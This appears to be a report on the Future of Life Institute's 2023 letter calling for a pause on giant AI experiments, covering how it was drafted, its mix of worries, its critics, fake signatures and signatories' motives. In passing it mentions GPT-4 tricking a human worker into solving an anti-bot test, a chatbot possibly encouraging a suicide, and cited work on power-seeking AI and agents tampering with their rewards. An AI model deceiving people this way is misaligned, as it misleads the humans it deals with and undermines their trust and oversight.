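# How the Future of Life Institute's 2023 pause letter spoke to people with different worries about AI

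## How the letter was written and what it says (March 2023)

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, calls on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was a language model that the American company OpenAI had released that month. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The laboratories did not pause, but a long argument followed, much of it about the reasons for the demand. A single paragraph of the letter raises propaganda, lost jobs, machines that might replace humanity and the loss of control of civilisation. In 2023 different groups held these worries, and some of them thought that attention to one worry drew attention away from another.

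### FLI before the letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit founded in 2014. Its five founders include the physicists Max Tegmark, its president, and Anthony Aguirre, its executive director, as well as Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. FLI's *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* (2023), sent to the United Nations in the same month as the letter, describes the institute's work as fostering the benefits of technology and mitigating its risks.

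Aguirre told Filan (2025), who hosts a podcast on AI safety, that FLI began as a fairly academic group rather than a campaigning one, at a time when human-level AI seemed decades away. It funded what he called the first technical AI safety research grants, in 2015, and brought together academics, companies and a few policymakers before they regularly talked to each other.

Two texts from those years show what FLI could get people to agree on. FLI's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a four-paragraph open letter from January 2015, recommends more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and mentions "potential pitfalls" without naming any. Signers didn't have to give anything up. They included all three co-founders of the AI company DeepMind; Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher best known for warning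 that advanced AI could kill everyone.

The other text came out of a January 2017 conference at Asilomar in California, which CSER (2017), a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, described as the sequel to FLI's 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico. FLI's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) consists of 23 short statements under three headings. "Ethics and Values" covers privacy, shared prosperity, explanations for automated court decisions and an arms race in autonomous weapons. Under "Longer-term Issues", principle 21 concerns "catastrophic or existential risks". An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic harm to humanity's future. FLI had therefore put everyday and extreme concerns into one document six years before the pause letter, but under separate headings that let a reader tell them apart.

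In the 2023 pause letter, FLI asked the leading companies for something they did not want to give. Its earlier positions on autonomous weapons and nuclear weapons were, as Aguirre told Filan, "less directly contrary to the aims of the major companies". The list of prominent signatories reflects this difference. It includes three research scientists from DeepMind, one of them a co-founder of FLI, and the chief executive of Stability AI, which makes image generators, but not the head of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic, the laboratories closest to training a model larger than GPT-4.

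### Who wrote it

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, four months after its chatbot ChatGPT had made language models famous. FLI's letter is dated 22 March and became public on Wednesday 29 March. GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023) presented it as a response to the GPT-4 release. FLI spent the week before publication collecting signatures under an embargo, but somebody shared the letter on social media early, and false names got onto the list.

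FLI explained who wrote the letter in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023, "the FAQ"), published on 31 March. According to the FAQ, FLI staff wrote the text and consulted "AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell" (Russell is a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook), as well as the heads of several NGOs that work on AI. The other signatories had no part in writing it and learned of the letter only when FLI asked them to sign.

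The words "such as" in the FAQ mean there may have been other experts, and FLI named none of the heads of organisations, so we can't tell from it whether anyone who works mainly on, say, discrimination or labour saw a draft. FLI also didn't explain in the FAQ how it arrived at the particular worries in the letter.

Musk's role in the letter drew suspicion from the start because he had co-founded OpenAI and because the Musk Foundation was FLI's main funder, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023). Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting it. Tegmark's own role is less clear. The headline of Albergotti (2023), *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, calls him the author, but the article describes him as helping to lead the effort, which fits better with the FAQ.

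Tegmark also argued for a pause in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, recorded a few hours before FLI published the letter, according to *Summary: The case for halting AI development*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. According to the post, he expected human-level AI much sooner than most safety researchers did, thought safety research was falling behind, and concluded that only a coordinated global pause would allow the necessary changes. This argument about advanced AI would be enough to support the letter's demand, but the letter makes other arguments too.

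At least one phrase in the letter changed late. WIRED's *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* (2023) quoted the letter's demand with an extra clause, "(including the currently-being-trained GPT-5)". OpenAI told the magazine that it was not training GPT-5. The final letter does not include the clause, and WIRED later added a note that an earlier draft had contained an error. In April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still called the letter "sort of silly" because of the clause, Gizmodo reported.

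### The text in order

The letter opens with the claim that AI able to compete with human intelligence brings "profound risks to society and humanity". FLI supports this with two footnotes, one citing research and the other citing news stories in which Altman and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind voice concern about their own technology. The letter then quotes principle 20 of the Asilomar principles, that advanced AI could bring a profound change in the history of life on Earth and needs a matching level of planning. The words "existential risks" appear in the next principle, 21.

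FLI then complains that this planning is not happening. The letter says laboratories are in an "out-of-control race" to build "digital minds" that nobody, including their makers, can understand, predict or reliably control. FLI applies "out-of-control" to the race here, and so far describes the machines only as unpredictable.

FLI then asks four questions, each beginning "Should we". The first is whether to let machines fill our information channels with "propaganda and untruth". The second is whether to automate "all the jobs", including fulfilling ones. The third is whether to develop "nonhuman minds" that might in time "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and the fourth is whether to risk "loss of control of our civilization".

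Propaganda is a clear near-term harm, meaning damage that existing AI systems, or ones expected soon, can do. Bias and job losses are the other usual examples. The question about jobs is harder to classify, because some job losses were a near-term prospect in 2023, but automating "all the jobs" would take something close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the FAQ defines as AI that is competitive with the best humans at almost any task. Readers whose jobs were threatened and readers who expected AGI could both recognise their worry in the question.

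The phrase "nonhuman minds" clearly refers to advanced AI. AI safety researchers usually use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer direct or stop powerful AI systems. The letter uses the term more loosely, referring to control "of our civilization" without saying who or what would have it instead. This can be read as a warning about machines, but a reader who mainly distrusts large technology companies can also take it to be about them. The next sentence supports that reading: "Such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders."

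That sentence adds a different kind of reason, about who should decide. Someone who believes in democratic control can object to a few executives making the choice for everyone, even if they have no forecast about AI or think it will probably turn out well.

Journalists read the list as moving from familiar risks to remote ones. GBH went from disinformation and automated jobs to "more catastrophic future risks out of the realms of science fiction". WIRED also put jobs and misinformation first, followed by "the distant prospect" of AI systems that could replace humans.

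The letter then places the burden of proof on developers. It says they should build powerful systems only when they have good reason to be confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, and that this confidence must be stronger the greater a system's potential effects. The letter quotes OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced efforts to limit the growth of the computing power they use. FLI responds, "We agree. That point is now."

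The letter then calls for a pause that is public and verifiable and includes all key actors. If the laboratories cannot arrange one quickly, it says, governments should impose a moratorium. It asks laboratories and independent experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, that make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

FLI also limited the demand. The letter describes the pause as "merely a stepping back" from the race to ever-larger models, and exempts AI development in general. The FAQ specifies that systems already on the market could stay there and that the pause would affect very few developers. The letter does not define "more powerful than GPT-4", but in the FAQ FLI suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy for power, so that a pause could apply above some threshold. Russell, one of the two experts FLI named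 as consulted, complained on the World Economic Forum's podcast in 2023 that people misread the letter as a ban on AI research. He said the pause was meant to let regulation catch up with the technology.

The last substantial part is a list of what governments and developers should build in parallel. It has seven items:

- regulatory authorities dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
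- provenance and watermarking systems, which help people tell real material from synthetic and trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public funding for technical AI safety research
- well-resourced institutions to cope with economic and political disruption, "especially to democracy"

FLI conceded in the FAQ that all this work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and said the pause could help gather the political will for it.

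The letter ends on a friendly note, with the prospect of a long "AI summer" in which humanity enjoys the systems it already has while society adapts. FLI cites four precedents for stopping: human cloning, heritable changes to human genes, gain-of-function research (experiments that give pathogens new abilities, such as spreading more easily) and eugenics.

### Several reasons for one demand

In the middle of the letter, FLI asks four questions that each invite the answer no. Any one no is a reason to slow down, so the case for a pause doesn't depend on all four worries being sound. A reader who finds talk of nonhuman minds absurd can still support a pause out of concern about propaganda.

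Suppose, for illustration, that a reader gives each of the four worries a 30 per cent chance of being serious enough to justify a pause. If the worries were independent, the chance that at least one is serious enough would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 per cent, while the chance that all four are would be below 1 per cent. They are not independent, since anyone who doubts that nonhuman minds are coming will also doubt that we could lose control to them, so the combined chance for at least one is lower than 76 per cent. It is still above 30 per cent, because the propaganda worry doesn't depend on AGI.

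Phrasing these lines as questions also helps. FLI says only that machines "might eventually" replace us and gives no date or probability, so a sceptic has little to refute.

But the reasons do not all support this demand equally well. A halt to training systems more capable than any yet built is exactly what people who fear losing control of such systems want. It does much less for people who fear propaganda, because GPT-4 and weaker models could already produce it in bulk and would have stayed in use during the pause. The same is true for people worried about jobs that existing models could take over. For these readers the letter needs a further premise, that society is short of time, which people can accept even if they disagree about what is coming. FLI did supply that premise. The letter's closing paragraph includes the phrase "Give society a chance to adapt", and Akhil (2023), in *Future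 of Life Institute Newsletter*, summed up the letter for FLI's subscribers: "The key message is this: Our societies need time to adapt."

People who signed the letter put their names to all of its reasons for a pause, even if they accepted only one. The computer scientist Peter Stone signed, but told WIRED that he did not agree with everything in the letter and had no personal concern about existential dangers.

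### The footnotes and the remedies

The letter's evidence is just as broad. FLI supports the opening claim about "profound risks" with twelve works in the first footnote. They are listed alphabetically, so *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a critique of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, appears directly above *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on machines that far exceed human ability. FLI did not group the works by concern. The count below uses this report's own grouping, based largely on the titles, and another reader might classify one or two works differently.

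Roughly three of the twelve deal with near-term harms. They are the paper by Bender and colleagues, one by Laura Weidinger and colleagues on the ethical and social risks of language models, and one by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues on how such models could affect the labour market.

Seven of the works, including Bostrom's book, deal with advanced AI. Joseph Carlsmith asks whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, Michael Cohen and colleagues study how advanced agents might tamper with their own rewards, and Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika apply existential-risk analysis to AI research. Richard Ngo writes about the alignment problem, the challenge of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. The last two are books by people close to the letter, *Human Compatible* by Russell (whom FLI consulted) and *Life 3.0* by Tegmark.

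Two of the cited works, Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* and a paper by Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen, address concerns on both sides. The paper treats present-day AI as a potential existential risk factor. According to Reuters, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argued that AI already in use could influence decisions about climate change and nuclear war. Dori-Hacohen was among the cited researchers who objected to the letter within days.

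By this count, more than half of the literature concerns advanced AI, although two of the four questions are about propaganda and jobs. Most of the remedies, by contrast, would be useful even if AGI never came. The table pairs the remedies with the worries, and these pairings are also editorial judgments.

| Worry in the letter | Works cited in the first footnote | Remedies that fit it best |
|---|---|---|
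| Propaganda and untruth | Bender and colleagues; Weidinger and colleagues | Provenance and watermarking systems |
| Automation of jobs | Eloundou and colleagues | Institutions for economic and political disruption |
| Nonhuman minds that replace us | Bostrom; Tegmark; Ngo | Public funding for technical AI safety research |
| Loss of control | Russell; Carlsmith; Cohen and colleagues; Hendrycks and Mazeika; Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen | Tracking of capable systems and computing power; the pause itself |

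Regulators, audits and liability apply to more than one worry about AI. A liability law, for example, could cover both a defamatory chatbot and a system that escapes its operators' control.

### What the body leaves out

The word "extinction" does not appear in the pause letter. "Existential" appears only in the titles of cited works and in signatories' affiliations, such as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The closest phrases in the body are a reference to minds that might "replace us" and a later one to technologies with "potentially catastrophic effects on society". The Center for AI Safety, a Californian non-profit, made a different choice two months later, when it built a one-sentence statement around "the risk of extinction from AI".

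The letter also leaves out bias and discrimination. This omission is stranger, because they were the main subject of an established field of research and two of the works in the footnote, by Bender and colleagues and by Weidinger and colleagues, discuss them at length. FLI did raise the topic elsewhere. Two days after the letter came out, Akhil put "bias and discrimination" first in the FLI newsletter's list of harms that call for better governance, followed by misinformation, autonomous weapons, intellectual property theft, effects on labour markets and environmental damage. The FAQ, published the same day, has a similar list. Of the newsletter's harms, only misinformation and the effects on work appear in the letter's four questions.

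## Critics of the mixture and FLI's replies (March and April 2023)

Criticism of the pause letter started the day it came out, and the critics disagreed with each other almost as much as with FLI. Meyer (2023), in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, sorted their arguments into five groups. Some critics opposed any pause, because the industry had too much money at stake, because China would carry on, or because a government ban would set a bad precedent. FLI answered the point about China in the FAQ, saying that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. The rest of the criticism concerned the letter's reasons and whether they justified a pause.

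### The researchers FLI cited

Bender, Gebru and colleagues publicly rejected the letter, whose first footnote begins by citing their 2021 paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. The paper warned about the energy that large language models use, the biases they absorb from internet text, and people's tendency to find meaning in whatever sounds fluent. It used the term "stochastic parrot" for a system that strings words together by probability without reference to meaning.

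On 31 March the research institute DAIR published a response to the letter, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, which they said they had proposed in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations. They linked the letter to longtermism, an ethical position centred on humanity's very long-term survival. In their view, longtermism ignores the harm AI already does. They also argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" puts responsibility on the machines when it belongs to the people who build them.

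Gebru and colleagues also objected to the idea that society needs time to adapt, the premise that lets the letter's different worries support one demand. They saw the race between laboratories as a set of decisions that companies make for profit, and thought regulators should change those decisions rather than give everyone else longer to get used to the results. Adding a few harms to the letter would not have settled this disagreement.

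Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut and co-author of another cited paper, told Reuters that she agreed with some points in the letter but not with the way FLI had cited her work. She said AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to make existential risks worse.

Tegmark replied, also to Reuters, "If we cite someone, it just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence." He added that it didn't mean they endorsed the letter, or that FLI endorsed everything they thought. This rule is reasonable and makes his defence easy to check. In the sentence in question, FLI cites extensive research as evidence that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could be very dangerous for people and their societies.

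The citation of *Stochastic Parrots* fails by Tegmark's rule. *Stochastic Parrots* says that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when language models do well on tests of understanding, and much of the harm it describes comes from people mistaking fluent text for real understanding. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, quoted Bender's complaint that the risks had "never been about 'too powerful A.I.'". Bender instead listed concentrated power, oppression, and damage to the information ecosystem and the natural ecosystem.

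The paper does not support the sentence that carries the footnote, but FLI could have cited it elsewhere in the letter. In the 2021 paper, Bender and colleagues criticised institutions for apparently competing to build ever larger models, which is close to the letter's complaint about a race. According to Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, Bender granted on Twitter that AI laboratories were in an out-of-control race, but denied that anyone had built a "digital mind" or was about to.

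Dori-Hacohen's case is less clear. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) borrowed the idea of a risk factor from the philosopher Toby Ord. A risk factor makes a catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one, whether or not it is a catastrophe itself. One of their examples is rivalry between states over AI, which could block international cooperation, discourage safety precautions and raise the chance of armed conflict, even without AGI.

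FLI cited Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen for a claim about highly capable AI, but their main point was that existential risk from AI doesn't depend on high capability. The citation can still be defended, because if today's systems can add to existential risk, human-competitive ones presumably can too. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also accept that some of the dangers from AGI are real. Their paper would have served FLI better as an argument for treating everyday and extreme risks together.

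Other cited researchers objected, but Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told Reuters that he stood by the letter because it was sensible to consider unlikely events with devastating consequences.

### Present harms

Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". The philosopher Émile Torres complained to Popular Science that the letter did not mention social justice or the harm that companies like OpenAI had already done. Torres pointed to reports of poverty-level pay for Kenyan contractors who reviewed graphic content for ChatGPT. Gebru and colleagues listed three kinds of ongoing harm and said that the letter addressed none of them.

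In its FAQ, FLI answered "Absolutely not" to the question of whether it was unconcerned about present harms, and then listed harms. The table compares that list with the body of the letter and the statement by Gebru and colleagues.

| Harm | The letter | The FAQ | Gebru and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| False or synthetic content | "Propaganda and untruth" | Misinformation | Synthetic media |
| Work | Automation of "all the jobs" | Adverse impact on labour | Exploitation of workers |
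| Discrimination | Absent | Discrimination and bias | Synthetic media that reproduce oppression |
| Concentrated power | Only the line about "unelected tech leaders" | Concentration of economic power | Concentration of power in a few hands |
| Weapons | Absent | Weaponisation | Absent |
| Environment | Absent | Environmental degradation | Absent |
| Use of people's data | Absent | Absent | "Massive data theft" |

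The FAQ clearly covers more concerns than the letter. Gebru and colleagues overstated their case a little, since the letter does mention propaganda and ask for watermarking, which they welcomed. But the FAQ's list can show only what FLI cared about, and doesn't change the text of the letter people signed.

FLI also replied that it had supported the EU's AI Act and liability directive, a risk management framework from the American standards agency NIST, action by the US Federal Trade Commission against misleading claims about AI, and arms control for autonomous weapons. Supporting such measures is better evidence of concern than listing worries, which takes little effort.

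FLI later strengthened its answer. At the start of April, its FAQ acknowledged the harms and thanked the people working to expose them; Fox Business quoted this version in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In the later version, FLI adds that the harms are "deeply concerning and merit work to solve".

FLI's main argument was that present harms and long-term risks are "not mutually exclusive challenges". That is true, but two real problems can still compete for the attention of journalists and regulators, and this was most of the critics' complaint. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* that long-term worries had "sucked up the oxygen" and diverted resources from pressing problems. In a tweet that Techdirt quoted, Narayanan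 called the long-term concerns valid but said people had repeatedly used them to draw attention away from present harms. Neither side offered figures to show whether this had happened.

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, made a fuller case than FLI did for caring about both AI's present risks and its extreme ones, though he was answering an editorial in *Nature* rather than the letter's critics. Price, a philosopher and former academic director of a Cambridge centre on existential risk, granted that time and money are finite. But he argued that regulators have to deal with both kinds of risk, that choices about today's AI can constrain later ones, and that addressing the risks together wastes less effort. He also argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. That is a good reason not to dismiss extreme risks, but it doesn't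 settle how regulators should divide their time between the two kinds.

### Hype

Meyer quoted Bender calling the letter "unhinged A.I. hype, helping those building this stuff sell it". Kapoor and Narayanan called it an example of "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates the powers of the thing it criticises. They singled out the claim that AI systems are "becoming human-competitive at general tasks", for which FLI had cited OpenAI's own report on GPT-4 and one other paper. They argued that a model's scores on exams designed for people reveal little about its usefulness in the real world. They also feared that exaggeration would encourage companies to lock their models down, making it harder for outsiders to study the risks.

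FLI gave two answers in the FAQ. In the first, it defended the forecast by arguing that current systems were already quite general, that many leading scientists thought AGI was achievable, that many laboratories were trying to build it, and that no law of nature prevents it. FLI therefore assumed that AGI was possible and would come sooner than many expected, but admitted that it might be wrong.

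The second is for readers who still think AGI is hype, and begins "That's OK". FLI says that these systems, whatever they are called, are growing more powerful with no known upper limit, and that malicious people can use them and ordinary users can come to harm. It gives three examples. Researchers showed in 2022 that a model meant for designing medicines could generate novel biochemical weapons, GPT-4 tricked a human worker into solving a test meant to keep bots out, and a person died by suicide after talking to what FLI called a "GPT clone".

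Even a complete sceptic about AGI can accept these reasons for caution. But they are weak support for the pause, because all three involve systems that already existed, and a halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4 would not have affected those. To support the pause on these grounds, the sceptic also has to believe that stronger models would bring worse surprises. That assumption is plausible, but it brings back part of the forecast that this answer was supposed to avoid.

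By late 2026 AI had moved far beyond GPT-4, and the strongest models could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. FLI's assumption of rapid progress therefore looks much better than it did to the critics of 2023. But Bender and Narayanan also said that alarming talk about AI helps the companies that sell it, which could be true however fast AI improves. FLI didn't answer this criticism in the FAQ, except to say it believed the laboratories themselves would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue.

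### Whether a pause fits the reasons

Kapoor and Narayanan agreed with FLI that misinformation, effects on labour and safety were three of the main risks of AI. But they thought the letter described a speculative version of each risk and left out one that was already hurting people.

On propaganda, they argued that false text is easy to produce but hard to distribute. Freely available models had been able to write disinformation for a while, but the critics had seen no prominent cases of anyone using them to spread it. They were more worried about people trusting plausible but wrong answers. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles, and later found errors in 41 of them.

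They expected AI to shift power from workers to a few companies long before it made everyone redundant. Companies had built image generators from artists' work without paying or crediting them, and the people who filtered toxic content for ChatGPT earned less than two dollars an hour. They described security flaws rather than the nonhuman minds and loss of control in the letter. Chatbots can leak confidential details, and hackers could turn personal assistants against their owners.

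All of these problems can arise without a model stronger than GPT-4, so a pause on training one would not address them. Kapoor and Narayanan also doubted that containment could work. The knowledge needed to build language models was widespread and the cost was falling, and a compressed model based on Meta's LLaMA, in the same class as GPT-3, could already run on a 2020 laptop. They preferred rules on product safety and consumer protection, which can differ between applications such as search engines and medical tools.

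FLI's best reply to this is in the letter. Besides the pause, FLI asked for watermarking, auditing, liability for harm and institutions to cope with economic disruption, and it wanted research to focus on making existing systems "more accurate, safe, interpretable", among other qualities. More accurate models would help with the kind of errors CNET found, and a liability law could cover harm from a hijacked assistant. Meyer's summary of Kapoor and Narayanan's objection, that the letter proposes nothing to mitigate the harms of today's AI, is therefore too strong. But the list does have gaps, with nothing specific for artists whose work companies have used or for the people who clean up training data.

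It is also awkward for FLI, because none of these measures requires a pause. A government can demand watermarks or impose liability while laboratories keep training models. FLI hoped the pause would build political will for such measures, and cited UNESCO, which had used the letter to urge its member states to move faster on AI ethics. Kapoor and Narayanan expected the opposite. They called a pause a "feel-good" intervention that distracts from harder policy debates, such as whether to tax AI companies and spend the money on the arts.

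UNESCO's appeal is weak evidence for FLI, since urging governments to act doesn't mean they will. But FLI did follow up on the letter's list of policy measures, publishing separate recommendations, *Policymaking in the Pause*, on 12 April. For someone worried about deployed systems, the measures are the useful part of the letter, and the pause helps only if it makes them more likely to be adopted.

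### Yudkowsky's refusal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had signed FLI's 2015 letter, refused to sign this one because he thought it understated the danger and was "asking for too little". He wrote in TIME on 29 March that a six-month pause would be better than nothing and that he respected everyone who had signed. But he thought that building an AI smarter than humans, under anything like current conditions, would most likely kill everyone on Earth. He believed that making such a system safe could reasonably take thirty years or more, so six months would be far too short.

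He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Countries would cap the computing power that anyone could use for training, lower the cap over time, track every GPU (the type of chip used for training) that manufacturers sold, and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He also worried that developers might create conscious minds without knowing it, a moral concern that the letter leaves out.

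FLI did not address Yudkowsky in the FAQ, but the letter partly answers his objection to the length of the pause. It calls for a pause of "at least 6 months" and for protocols that make systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view of the problem could read that standard as requiring an indefinite stop, although the letter does not make the end of the pause depend on meeting it.

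His complaint about the tone is harder to answer. He said the key issue was what happens after AI becomes smarter than people, and that "human-competitive" was the wrong threshold. Bender had rejected the same phrase as an overstatement. FLI could hardly have satisfied both of them, and a letter predicting everyone's death would probably have lost signatories like Peter Stone, who was not personally concerned about existential dangers.

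### What a signature meant

Some signatories had publicly hedged their support. FLI responded in the FAQ that not all signatories agreed with it "a hundred percent" and "that's OK", since it did not think full consensus on all the difficult issues was possible. That is fair to the signatories, but it weakens the signature total as evidence, because readers can't tell from it how many people feared propaganda and how many feared extinction.

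The names therefore mattered a good deal, and some of the genuine signatories drew criticism. Dori-Hacohen told Reuters it was "pretty rich" for Musk to sign a letter warning of untruth, given reports that misinformation had risen on Twitter since he bought it. Reuters also issued a correction saying that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to FLI, not the primary one.

Other signatures were fake. Gorrell's *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* reported that Sam Altman and Bill Gates had appeared at the top of the list before the press embargo ended. Altman's name made it look as if the head of OpenAI was calling on his own company to stop. Aguirre told Gorrell that both signatures were fake, and that FLI had removed them and tightened its checks. Altman's name then appeared again, followed by the rapper Ja Rule's. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on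 AI development* mentions two more false signatories, Chinese President Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, though LeCun had signed FLI's 2015 letter.

FLI stopped displaying new names while it caught up on checking them, and said it had directly verified the ones near the top. Several people who work in AI had already told Gorrell privately that some of the names shocked them, and that they trusted none of the list because it was "basically impossible to vet".

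## Why people signed, and what Tegmark said the letter was for (April to September 2023)

The number of signatures is uncertain. Akhil put it at over 30,000 in FLI's newsletter of 31 March 2023, but five weeks later the total was 27,565. The earlier figure probably included names that FLI had not yet verified. A September press release from FLI, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), gives "more than 30,000". The counter on the letter's page has since reached 31,810.

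### Asking the signatories

The best evidence of why people signed comes from *Why They're Worried*, by Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly all the early signatories at MIT, asking for a half-hour interview and offering two online forms to people who were too busy. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories. The interviewees came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

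Struckman and Kupiec wrote the paper for a university course, without peer review, and admitted to an "exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias". They approached only early signatories, so their interviews don't cover the tens of thousands who signed later. People with reservations may also have been more willing to reply than people who simply agreed. Most of the interviews date from late April and early May, after a month of public criticism that could have made signatories more inclined to stress their doubts.

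The forms asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the letter reflected their thoughts, whether a moratorium was necessary and whether one would happen. Struckman and Kupiec charted the answers at the end of their paper, but in the text they gave no figures for them and wrote of "many" or "several" signatories. The paper is therefore good evidence that people signed for certain reasons, but not of how common each reason was.

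### A pause that few expected

Almost none of the contributors had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, who runs a research and development company, doubted that anybody who signed expected one. Some still liked the idea. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry who works on neuroethics, thought it would be wise to "give everybody a chance to breathe a bit". A large majority believed that companies were developing AI too fast but did not agree with the apocalyptic scenario they found in parts of the letter.

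Many signatories hoped to influence others, and some wanted to help the developers, whom they saw as trapped by competition. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, said the companies had no interest in destroying the world but did not trust each other to stop. Reiner thought the letter gave "some cover to companies for being cautious", but Perilli doubted that anyone with a chance to build the first AGI would let researchers or ethicists get in the way.

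Other signatories were addressing governments. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, said, "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Others wanted to reach the public. Joe Kwon, who studies how to make models behave as expected in unfamiliar situations, said he would be happy if the letter drew attention to the risks and to proposed regulation, even if the moratorium failed.

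People with these aims could sign without believing in the pause, and some signed despite believing little of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". He valued it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. "Doomsday is not upon us," he said, and he wanted people to deal with present dangers. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, of Northeastern University, thought the letter's request and reasons were both wrong, but expected its famous signatories to give it an impact.

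Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory at the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa, held views closer to the letter's. He said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, but "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe". His worries were also mixed. He talked about scams and mass unemployment, and said that with AI there may be futures in which "you only have one shot at getting something right".

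James Koppel, who trains software engineers, worried most about existential risk. He argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity. He also described the letter as an attempt to "get as many people on board as possible" around some common ground. Of the remarks Struckman and Kupiec reported, this comes closest to saying that FLI made the letter broad to attract different groups. But it is a signatory's interpretation. Struckman and Kupiec do not report that Koppel helped to write the letter, and according to the FAQ, only FLI staff and a few people they consulted were involved in writing it. Still, his description fits what happened, since he and Vardi both signed it.

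FLI accepted partial agreement in its FAQ, but the list of names shows no reservations, and most readers would take a professor's signature as support for the letter's reasons. Struckman and Kupiec thought that expert signatures gave the letter the credibility that made it famous, while the public treated the experts as one group of supporters. Vardi and Baeza-Yates therefore knowingly lent authority to claims they rejected. The anonymous signatory who "didn't read it all" may not have known which claims they were supporting.

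### What worried them

Nearly all the interviewees' fears began with the problem that even the developers don't understand how large models reach their answers. Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards), compared releasing such models to building a new kind of bridge and letting the public try it out.

Interviewees often raised misinformation and jobs, the subjects of the letter's first two questions. Barto expected propagandists to use AI to manipulate politics, and Vardi feared a flood of more convincing phishing emails. Most interviewees mentioned job losses. Samuel Tenka, a doctoral student at MIT who writes and does mathematics, felt "vaguely threatened", because in many jobs AI "just needs to be good enough" to replace people.

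They also raised worries that the letter leaves out or barely mentions. Camilo Rojas of the MIT Media Lab objected to products that present ChatGPT as a "coach", because people form strong bonds with coaches and a chatbot could hurt their feelings or affect their relationships without anyone intending it. Baeza-Yates pointed to a suicide in Belgium that a chatbot may have encouraged. Reiner thought a few companies were close to being more powerful than the largest nation states.

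Winfield was angry about the Kenyan workers who moderate content for technology companies, for little pay and with no psychological support. Torres, and Gebru and colleagues, had attacked the letter for ignoring this kind of exploitation, but Winfield signed it. He disagreed with them less about the harms of AI than about whether this letter would help. Very few interviewees mentioned the environment, which had been one of the main concerns of *Stochastic Parrots*.

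A much larger survey suggests that these worries extended beyond the people who answered Struckman and Kupiec. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports how concerned 1,345 AI researchers were about eleven possible scenarios over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86 per cent calling it a substantial or extreme concern. It was followed by the manipulation of public opinion (79 per cent), dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses (73 per cent), authoritarian rulers using AI to control people (73 per cent) and worsening inequality (71 per cent). The survey does not show whether respondents were concerned about a scenario because they thought it likely or because they thought it disastrous.

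### Tegmark's account in September

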